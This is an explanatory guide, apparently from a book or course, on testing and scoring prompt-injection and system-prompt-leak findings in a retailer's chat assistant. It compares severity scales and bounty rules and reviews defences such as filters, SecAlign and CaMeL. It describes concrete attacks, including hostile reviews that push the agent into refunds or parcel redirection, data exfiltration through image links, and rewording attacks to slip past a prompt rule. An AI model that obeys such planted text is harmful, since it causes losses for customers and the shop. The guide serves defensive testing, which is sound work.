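CVSS suits a flaw like the leaked address. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) uses almost the same case, a chatbot whose order lookup returns another customer's details, as an example of an AI flaw that CVSS can score. In version 3.1, a simple attack over the internet that seriously harms confidentiality scores 6.5 (medium) if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 7.5 (high) if not. Anyone can open an account with the retailer in a minute, so the retailer can reasonably treat the flaw as high even if the attack requires one.

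The leaked system prompt is harder to score. Its CVSS score is 0 if the tester enters no loss of confidentiality and 5.3, which is medium, if the tester enters a low loss. The score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the tester considers the prompt confidential, and CVSS provides no way to decide whether it is.

CVSS has no field for a success rate either. The tester can mark an attack as simple or complex, but an attack that works 8% of the time might fit either description.

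*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) points out that version 3.1 also has no native way to represent attacks that multiply a service's costs or trap an agent in a loop of tool calls. An attacker could run up the retailer's model bill all weekend while the chat stayed online, so the attack wouldn't count as a loss of availability. The paper describes version 4.0 as better suited to such systems.

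Version 4.0 can still give low scores to harmful material. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined malicious skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. Skills that exposed data had a mean score of 1.84, and those with prompt injection 3.57, both in the low band. The paper attributes the low scores to rating the package alone, which doesn't capture the harm that arises when an agent follows the instructions.

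Barlow recommends a separate scale, agreed with the customer, for harm to reputation or breaches of regulations. Hateful language in an advert for a children's book would do far more damage than the same words on an internal page, though neither gives an attacker access to a system. Barlow's employer, Intigriti, designs such scales for its clients.

### Scoring what an agent can do

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adds the risks of autonomous agents to CVSS. It was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to Spektion. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Its formula was:

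AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2 × 0.97 × 1.0

AARS is a score from 0 to 10 for how much the agent's abilities amplify the flaw. The 0.97 reflects that the researchers had demonstrations of the attacks but no reports of criminals using them. The 1.0 is a factor for existing protections, which didn't reduce the score here.

Because the formula takes an average, it often lowers the CVSS score. In one of the paper's calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 became 6.3. The AARS would have had to exceed 9.4 to raise the CVSS score. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the high band. A retailer that compares an AIVSS score with an ordinary CVSS score could therefore fix the wrong flaw first.

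*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading the worst action an agent took on a scale from L0 to L6. At L0, the agent does only what the user asked. The grade rises if the agent uses extra privileges, reaches data outside the task or does something irreversible. L6 is for a chain of escalating actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the sent message. In the paper's tests, the attack success rate against one defence was zero, but the agent still took an action that reached outside its task.

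The grades come from the log of the agent's actions, so ordinary code can assign them. Language models used as judges mostly agreed with the code but tended to miss the escalating chains. At the retailer, such a scale would distinguish a review that triggers an unnecessary lookup from one that triggers a refund, even if both succeed equally often. The retailer would still need to estimate the harm to its own customers.

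### Leaks and injections without shown harm

Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, gave prompt injection the highest priority, P1, by default in the March 2025 version of its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2025). On Microsoft's severity scale, by contrast, extracting a system prompt is "not considered to be a vulnerability". Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also lists prompt leaks, and injections that affect only the attacker, among the issues that typically earn nothing.

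A report on Eurostar's chatbot also led to a dispute about severity. mldangelo argued that a finding is a vulnerability only if someone crossed a security boundary and demonstrated the harm. By this standard, the report contained one low-severity web bug, the unsafe display of HTML, and several suggestions for improvement. Getting past the guardrail only let the tester steer a public help bot that had no tools. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their own system prompts, so a leaked prompt isn't necessarily sensitive. mldangelo's assessment would have been different if the tester had read another customer's chat, changed a booking or run a script in an employee's browser.

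However, the tester at Pen Test Partners had no permission to try reading other customers' chats. Harm went unproven partly for that reason, so the lack of proof doesn't show that harm was impossible. A commissioned tester can find out by using one test account to try to read another's chats.

Companies that receive such reports often reject them. Bounty platforms use "informative" for a report that is accurate but needs no immediate action, and "won't fix" means the company has decided not to change the behaviour. According to TecnetOne, the engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft's Copilot, including a system prompt leak, and was told that none met the company's definition of a vulnerability. Tenable found that a filename could carry a prompt injection into GitHub's coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor considered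 this a matter for Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project, and not a security issue.

Thacker, who earns bounties for reporting prompt injection, estimates in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025) that in about 95% of cases the injection only delivers the attack. The actual flaw is whatever the application then allows, such as loading an image from any website or sending an email without the user's approval. Titling a report "prompt injection" hides this difference, and companies have rejected reports as duplicates when the flaws needed separate fixes. The category can also affect the payment. Microsoft's Copilot programme pays up to $20,000 for a critical access control flaw but up to $8,000 for critical inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection.

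In the other 5% or so, the model's judgement is the product. Thacker's example is an assistant that reads security logs and raises alerts. If an attacker can write text in the logs that makes the assistant ignore a real threat, the injection itself is the vulnerability, because no permission check would help.

The tester can report the harmless leak as informational and note what would change the rating, such as adding a password to the prompt. The critics are right that it shouldn't get a high rating, but their bounty programme rules cover what a company pays strangers for, while the retailer hired testers to find weaknesses before it connects more tools. Even mldangelo accepts that concern about future features is reasonable in an internal review.

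A company that accepts a report may block only the words the tester used. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that people often find another working phrasing the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives users false confidence. Companies may also never tell users about a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for such findings without issuing an advisory or a CVE, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for.

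### The OWASP list of August 2026

The tester will probably also label each finding with a category from the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) updated on 3 August. The last column shows how each risk might appear at the retailer.

| 2026 | Category | 2025 | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A review steers the assistant |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Ben sees Ann's address |
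| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can delete orders |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The chat supplier installs a tampered model |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | A false document enters the search index |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A loop of tool calls runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Ben extracts the tool descriptions |
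| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search returns Ann's letter to Ben |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The chat window runs a script |

Earlier editions relied on votes from practitioners. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs. The project gave the votes 75% of the weight and the incidents 25% because it didn't want a single year of imperfect data to overrule the voters.

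Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes the guide's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Companies that pay bounties without publishing anything would also lower the count, as would databases that file an injection under the flaw it exploited, which Thacker recommends. The low count is therefore weak evidence that defences are working.

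Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that voters were still thinking of chatbots that mislead a reader, whereas a false answer can now cause an agent to take a wrong action.

The votes and incidents were consistent on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving an assistant more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objected to its higher ranking, telling ReversingLabs that agents need enough agency to repair their own security flaws. His objection hardly applies to a shop's assistant, which has no reason to repair its own software.

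OWASP widened "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", which also covers other hidden instructions, such as tool schemas and retrieved policies. Its severity scale for this category runs from informational to critical. A leak is critical if it could lead to a large data theft or let an attacker run code on a server. OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover everything in the hidden context.

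A category's rank doesn't show how severe a finding is. A script that steals an employee's login belongs to the tenth category but could do more damage at the retailer than a review that makes the assistant rude. The report should also give the edition of the list, because the code LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption (Respan, 2026).

### How often companies fix what testers find

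Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 16,500 tests carried out over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Companies had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

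The typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds. The 38% figure seems to pool findings from many companies instead, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

Cobalt benefits if companies believe that AI applications are unusually risky. But its testers also produced the 12% figure, so a general habit of exaggerating wouldn't explain the difference. A likelier source of bias is that many AI applications are new and had never been tested, whereas older websites may have been repaired several times. Companies also choose which applications to have tested, so the figures don't describe AI applications in general.

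In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes the low fix rate largely to flaws inside models, which customers can't repair. He advises continuous testing, which would mean more business for Cobalt. If Thacker's estimate is roughly right, most of the flaws are in the application, where the customer's developers can fix them. If a tester reports only "prompt injection", those developers might think the flaw is beyond their control.

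### What the report contains

Another tester should be able to repeat each finding from the report alone. Microsoft asks people who report Copilot flaws for the conversation's identifier and a description of the attack, and the flaw has to work on the latest version. A hired tester can provide much more. Suppose the planted review caused 12 refunds in 150 conversations. The entry might look like this:

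| Part | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Title | Refund service pays without the customer's confirmation |
| Version | Date, model version, system prompt, and tool settings in staging |
| Starting access | An ordinary customer account, used to post a review through the public form |
| Steps | The review's text, the time of the crawler's run, Ben's exact question, and the conversation identifiers |
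| Result | 12 refunds in 150 new conversations (8%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 14%); none in 150 without the review |
| Evidence | The review in the model's logged input, the tool call that followed, and the matching entry in the test ledger |
| Missing check | The refund service didn't ask Ben to confirm or check that the shop owed the money |
| Severity | High, because Ann could refund only the signed-in customer's order; critical if that limit is ever removed |
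| Repair and retest | Require confirmation in the refund service, then send the same refund call without it |

The title names the missing check, so the developers know which program to change. The 150 conversations without the review show that the assistant doesn't issue such refunds on its own. The tester can also add a number from the CWE, a public catalogue of weakness types. GCVE's *CWE 1427* covers prompt injection, and an order lookup that accepts a number from the customer without checking it belongs under CWE-639.

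The report contains working attacks, so the tester should put their exact text in an appendix that only the people making the repairs can open. Screenshots should show canaries instead of real customers' details.

The report should also list the attacks that failed and how many times the testers tried each one. It should mark anything they had to leave out as "not tested", because a blank could look like a pass.

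## Which fixes hold when the test is repeated

Suppose the retailer's developers respond to the refund finding by adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the assistant to ignore requests in reviews. The testers replay the planted review in 150 new conversations and get no refunds, down from 12 before the change. After 150 failures, that review probably works less than 2% of the time. But the testers still don't know whether a reworded review would work, and an attacker would try that next.

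Besides changing the prompt, developers can choose a better-trained model, filter the text going in or out, or write rules in ordinary code that limit what a tool call may do. Changes to the prompt or the model, and most filters, make an attack less likely to work. A rule in the refund service can block the payment even when the attack has worked on the model.

### The April 2026 evaluation

Deep and colleagues used an attacking model to extract secrets from a system prompt, running it for up to 500 rounds of ten messages on most of their nine set-ups. It drew on more than 40 general approaches. Replies were scored from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for revealing each of the three secrets. The table gives the round in which a reply first scored at least 0.9.

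| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Screening of user messages, by fixed patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions, written into the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 |
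| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

Most of the defences failed suddenly. Scores stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a short retest could have missed the failure. Some attacks succeeded by asking the model to use a secret in a task instead of asking it to state the secret. A rule against revealing secrets didn't clearly cover such requests.

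The vendor Swept AI ran the evaluation with the University of Michigan. Each defence that broke was tested in only one long campaign, so the order of neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The output filter's perfect record covers only exact copies of the hidden text. The researchers also tested only single messages aimed at the system prompt. They didn't count how many genuine requests each defence blocked, so a filter that rejected every reply would have scored just as well.

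### Security and usefulness together

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its 60 tasks covered shopping, software projects and daily life, and combining them with planted instructions produced 560 attacked cases. Every task required the agent to change its plan partway through and to follow at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a notice to log in before checkout. The table's percentages are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

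| Type | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53 | 56 | 38 |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | 63 | 56 | 31 |
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | 55 | 52 | 28 |
| Model training | Meta SecAlign 70B | 55 | 53 | 9 |
| Input filter | ProtectAI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input filter | PIGuard | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Input filter | PromptGuard 2 | 60 | 21 | 27 |
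| Outside the model | Tool Filter | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Outside the model | Progent | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Outside the model | DRIFT | 30 | 27 | 1 |
| Outside the model | CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers chose older models such as GPT-4o because newer ones have probably been trained on the attack they used, but they report that the defences also struggled on GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5. They used one fixed attack template, so an attacker who adapts would do better than the results in the last column. Some of the same researchers created DRIFT and PIGuard, which had very different results.

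Changing the prompt's wording reduced the number of completed tasks little or not at all, but it stopped at most about a quarter of the attacks. It works much less well against people who adapt their attacks. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. A tester who retests a new rule in the retailer's prompt should plant text that doesn't contradict the rule. If the rule forbids following requests in reviews, the planted text can describe the refund as a step the shop needs to complete before answering the customer's question.

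Training the model to resist attacks works better. Meta SecAlign completed as many tasks as undefended GPT-4o and let through far fewer attacks, although adaptive attacks have broken it too. A newer method, described in *SecPO* (2026), trains the model against attacks that adapt during training. Compared with Meta SecAlign, it cut the average success rate of three adaptive attacks from 89.6% to 10.5%, with no general loss of usefulness. One attack in ten is still far too many for a refund tool. The retailer can rarely retrain its supplier's model, so in practice it benefits by choosing a model that has already had this kind of training. The retest should use attacks written after that model's release.

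### What filters block by mistake

The input filters in AgentDyn show that a defence can look excellent if nobody counts completed tasks. ProtectAI stopped 99% of attacks but also blocked nearly every task, because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. The retailer's help pages, for example, are full of instructions such as signing in and choosing an order before requesting a return. PromptGuard 2 rarely interfered with tasks when there was no attack. When it detected one, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the customer needed, and it still let through 27% of attacks.

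*PISmith* (2026) used an attacking model trained by trial and error to test seven prompt and filter defences. On average across 13 sets of tests on a small open model, no defence both resisted the attacks and kept the assistant useful.

To retest a filter, the tester needs genuine messages as well as hostile ones. The retailer could supply a thousand past customer questions, with personal details removed, and the tester would count how many the filter blocks. Angry complaints and messages that quote an earlier email are worth including because they can resemble attacks. The tester then rewords the attacks the filter caught. For an output filter, the tester asks for the canary with spaces between its characters or in a simple code.

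Replaying old attacks is not enough to test any of these defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On one small model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. A retest that only replayed the original report's attacks could therefore underestimate the success rate by about half.

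### Rules enforced outside the model

The missing checks described so far, such as who owns an order and how large a refund can be, belong in ordinary code. Such a rule blocks no legitimate requests if the retailer has described its policy correctly. If it hasn't, the rule blocks the same customers every time, such as people returning a gift that somebody else ordered. To test the rule, the tester can send the forbidden call directly and needs only a few attempts.

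These rules can't establish whether Ben wants his own parcel sent elsewhere. Progent tries to do this by checking each tool call against rules for the current task. A language model writes those rules from the user's request and may update them as the task proceeds. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on part of AgentDojo, running everything three times. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. When the researchers disguised the hostile action as an authorised step, to get the model to widen the rules and permit it, only 2.6% of the attacks worked.

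The researchers acknowledge that the disguise may simply have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They used only one small, weak model, and they work for LaunchSafe, a company developing similar security tools. With the fix in place, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further by setting its plan of action before any outside text arrives. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

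Suppose Ben asks the retailer's assistant to send order 5121 to the Leeds collection point listed on the help pages.

1. A *privileged model* reads Ben's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
page = search_help("collection points")
point = read_without_tools("Find the Leeds collection point", page)
change_address(order="5121", address=point)
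```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. The search returns a help page with Ann's hostile review at the bottom.
3. A *quarantined model* reads the page and extracts an address. It has no tools, so the review can't make it issue a refund. But the review may persuade it to return Ann's address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. The extracted address inherits the help page's label, because it came from that page.
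5. Before each call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels of the arguments. The retailer's policy might accept an address only from Ben's own message or the shop's list of collection points. This one came from a page that strangers can write on, so the interpreter refuses the change or asks Ben to approve it.

Willison's earlier design separated the two models but had no labels, so it would have sent the parcel to Ann. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, a term Hardy used for tokens that granted permission, but CaMeL's labels describe data.

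In the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) later ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on all 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed only 49 (51%). In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, which would probably happen less often with a stronger model. Most of the rest failed because a policy blocked them. The retailer should measure how many real requests its own policies block before it relies on the 77% figure.

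### Improvements to CaMeL, and gaps in it

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a task can be half done before a forbidden call is blocked. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a confirmation before any refund. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model where, and the model tries again. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had written the seven rules to be hard for CaMeL to express.

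A fixed plan still leaves an attacker some influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for everything that might appear. Hostile text can't add a branch, but it can steer the agent into an existing one. In one attack, an advert imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because the plan included closing cookie notices. At the retailer, a plan might include a refund for a lost parcel. Hostile text in a review could then make the quarantined model report the parcel lost, so the refund service should check the courier's record itself.

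A plan's branches can also leak data. If a plan uses a private staff note to choose between two public replies, the choice reveals something about the note even though neither reply contains it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and finds that labels have to follow such choices as well as the data itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further holes in CaMeL's defences. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), protecting each agent separately does not protect the group, because text that one agent reads can influence what another does. If the retailer has separate agents for deliveries and refunds, the tester should plant text where the delivery agent will read it and check whether it triggers calls by the refund agent.

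CaMeL isn't designed to stop false answers. If Ben only asks a question, the review can still make the quarantined model give him the wrong returns policy.

### Does strict separation cost too much?

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks on any model. It sets the agent's whole plan in advance, so the agent can't respond when a checkout page unexpectedly requires a login. Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo didn't expose this problem because only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan.

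A second problem with labels is that they tend to spread. Once the retailer's assistant has read Ben's address, a strict system treats everything the assistant writes afterwards as private and may stop it from searching a courier's public website. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with thousands of invented tasks and no language model. Fewer calls ended up labelled sensitive when agents could pass data directly to each other, or when only certain agents had the sensitive tools. But no arrangement prevented the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

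Defenders of separation can answer that AgentDyn's researchers told every agent to finish its task without asking the user to confirm anything, which removed one of CaMeL's ways of handling a doubtful step. They can also point to Foerster and colleagues' branching plans, which kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on screen-control tasks, which people had thought unsuited to fixed plans. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a policy blocks a step, instead of abandoning the task. The system completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks in its creators' tests, and they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

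People who see many requests for approval start to accept them without reading. This objection to asking more often is strongest for a general assistant that handles a person's email, files and shopping. A shop's customers mostly ask for a few predictable things and seldom change an address or claim a refund, so it is reasonable to have them confirm once each time they do.

### Simpler designs for a shop

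A retailer whose chatbot has four functions may not need CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. One of the paper's examples is a furniture retailer's support chatbot.

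One suggested fix for this chatbot is to limit it to a fixed list of actions. The model matches the customer's message to an action on the list, such as "show my latest order", and ordinary code displays the result. Because the model never reads the result, hostile text in an order or a help page can't influence the model. However, the assistant also can't summarise or explain what it found, and it rejects reasonable requests that aren't on the list.

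If the retailer wants the model to write the reply, the application can delete the customer's message from the context once the model has chosen a lookup. The model then writes the reply from only the cleaned-up request and the result, so Ben can't ask for the result as raw data or get his own wording into the reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the furniture shop's search doesn't include product reviews. In the running example it does, so the developers should keep reviews away from the model that can change addresses and issue refunds. Another model, without tools, can read them when a customer asks what other buyers thought. It can read each review separately and return only a yes or no, for instance on whether the buyer found the sofa comfortable, and ordinary code counts the answers. A hostile review can then change only its own answer, although Ann could still skew the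 count by posting fifty of them.

### The repaired assistant

Suppose the retailer makes these changes, as well as storing conversations on its server and keeping access keys in a vault:

- Each tool call carries a token for the signed-in customer, and the order system opens only that customer's orders.
- The refund service checks that the shop owes the money, applies the £50 limit and pays only the card used for the order.
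- Address changes and refunds wait until the customer confirms them on a page that ordinary code fills in from the tool call. For an address change, the page shows the old and new addresses side by side.
- The chat window loads no images or previews from outside. Ordinary code builds any links, and they lead only to the shop's own pages.
- The crawler leaves out the review sections of help pages.

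The hostile review now gets this far:

| Step | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ann posts the review | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The crawler indexes it | Succeeds | Usually stops here, unless the crawler mistakes the review for the shop's text |
| The model reads it and obeys | Happens in some conversations | Can still happen if the review was indexed |
| The model looks up a stranger's order | The shared credential opens it | Stops at the order system |
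| The model redirects Ben's parcel | The address changes | Stops unless Ben confirms Ann's address |
| The model requests a refund | The shop pays | Stops at the refund service, or at Ben's confirmation if the shop does owe the money |
| The reply contains an image address with Ben's data in it | The browser sends the data to Ann | Stops in the chat window |
| The reply tells Ben something false | Succeeds | Succeeds |

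The testers can check the lower rows without fooling the model. In staging, they can replace it with a short script that always writes the hostile tool call or reply. This shows what a completely compromised model could do, and the result stays the same when the retailer changes model supplier. The testers should then run ordinary requests with the real model to confirm that Ben can still change his own address.

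The last row has no equivalent fix. A false answer could give Ben a fraudster's phone number. Ordinary code can insert phone numbers and refund terms from the shop's records, but it can't check every sentence.

### What to test again after a change

A defence that depends on the model can fail when the model changes. In AgentDyn, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 12% to 4%, but the rate on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 12% to 15%. The retailer should specify an exact model version where the supplier allows it, because a general model name may start to refer to a newer model without any change in the retailer's code.

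| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusals, resistance to hostile text, choice of tools | All saved attacks in new conversations, a few long adaptive campaigns, and ordinary requests |
| System prompt | Any rule that exists only in the prompt | Attacks on those rules, and ordinary requests that the new wording might block |
| Tool, or a tool's permissions | Ownership checks, limits and confirmations | The permission matrix for that tool, and planted text that tries to trigger it |
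| Document source | Assumptions about who can write the text and who may read it | Planted instructions in the new source, and a search for its staff-only canary from Ben's account |

Small changes can interact with other parts of a deployment. Adding customers' photos to the help pages, for example, gives strangers a new way to reach every tool the model has, even if the change seems to affect only the search. The tester should first update the list of sources and tools, then look for new paths between them.

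The developers can automate the direct calls from the permission matrix and run them before every release. The large sets of attacks on the model cost more to run, so it makes sense to run them only when the model, its prompt or the content it reads changes.

### Checks while the assistant is running

Between tests, a separate program can check every tool call before it runs. On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which extends its guidance on AI agents towards this kind of runtime enforcement. The announcement includes no measurements of how well the standard works. Any such program can only apply the rules it has, so if the retailer's rules let a customer look up any order, the program will allow the lookup.

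Narisetty and colleagues recommend checking these programs against three requirements from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Every request must pass through the program, outsiders must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. To test the first requirement, the tester makes a tool call through every route to the assistant, including the mobile app and the email service, and looks for each call in the program's log. The tester then stops the program in staging. If the order lookup still works, the tools don't depend on the check, and an attacker who can crash the program can bypass the check.

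The log can also reveal a planted review that the crawler missed. If several customers' sessions request the same stranger's order within an hour, the order system will refuse each request, but the repeated refusals suggest that hostile text has reached the index. The tester can imitate this pattern in staging and measure how long the retailer's staff take to notice and remove the review.
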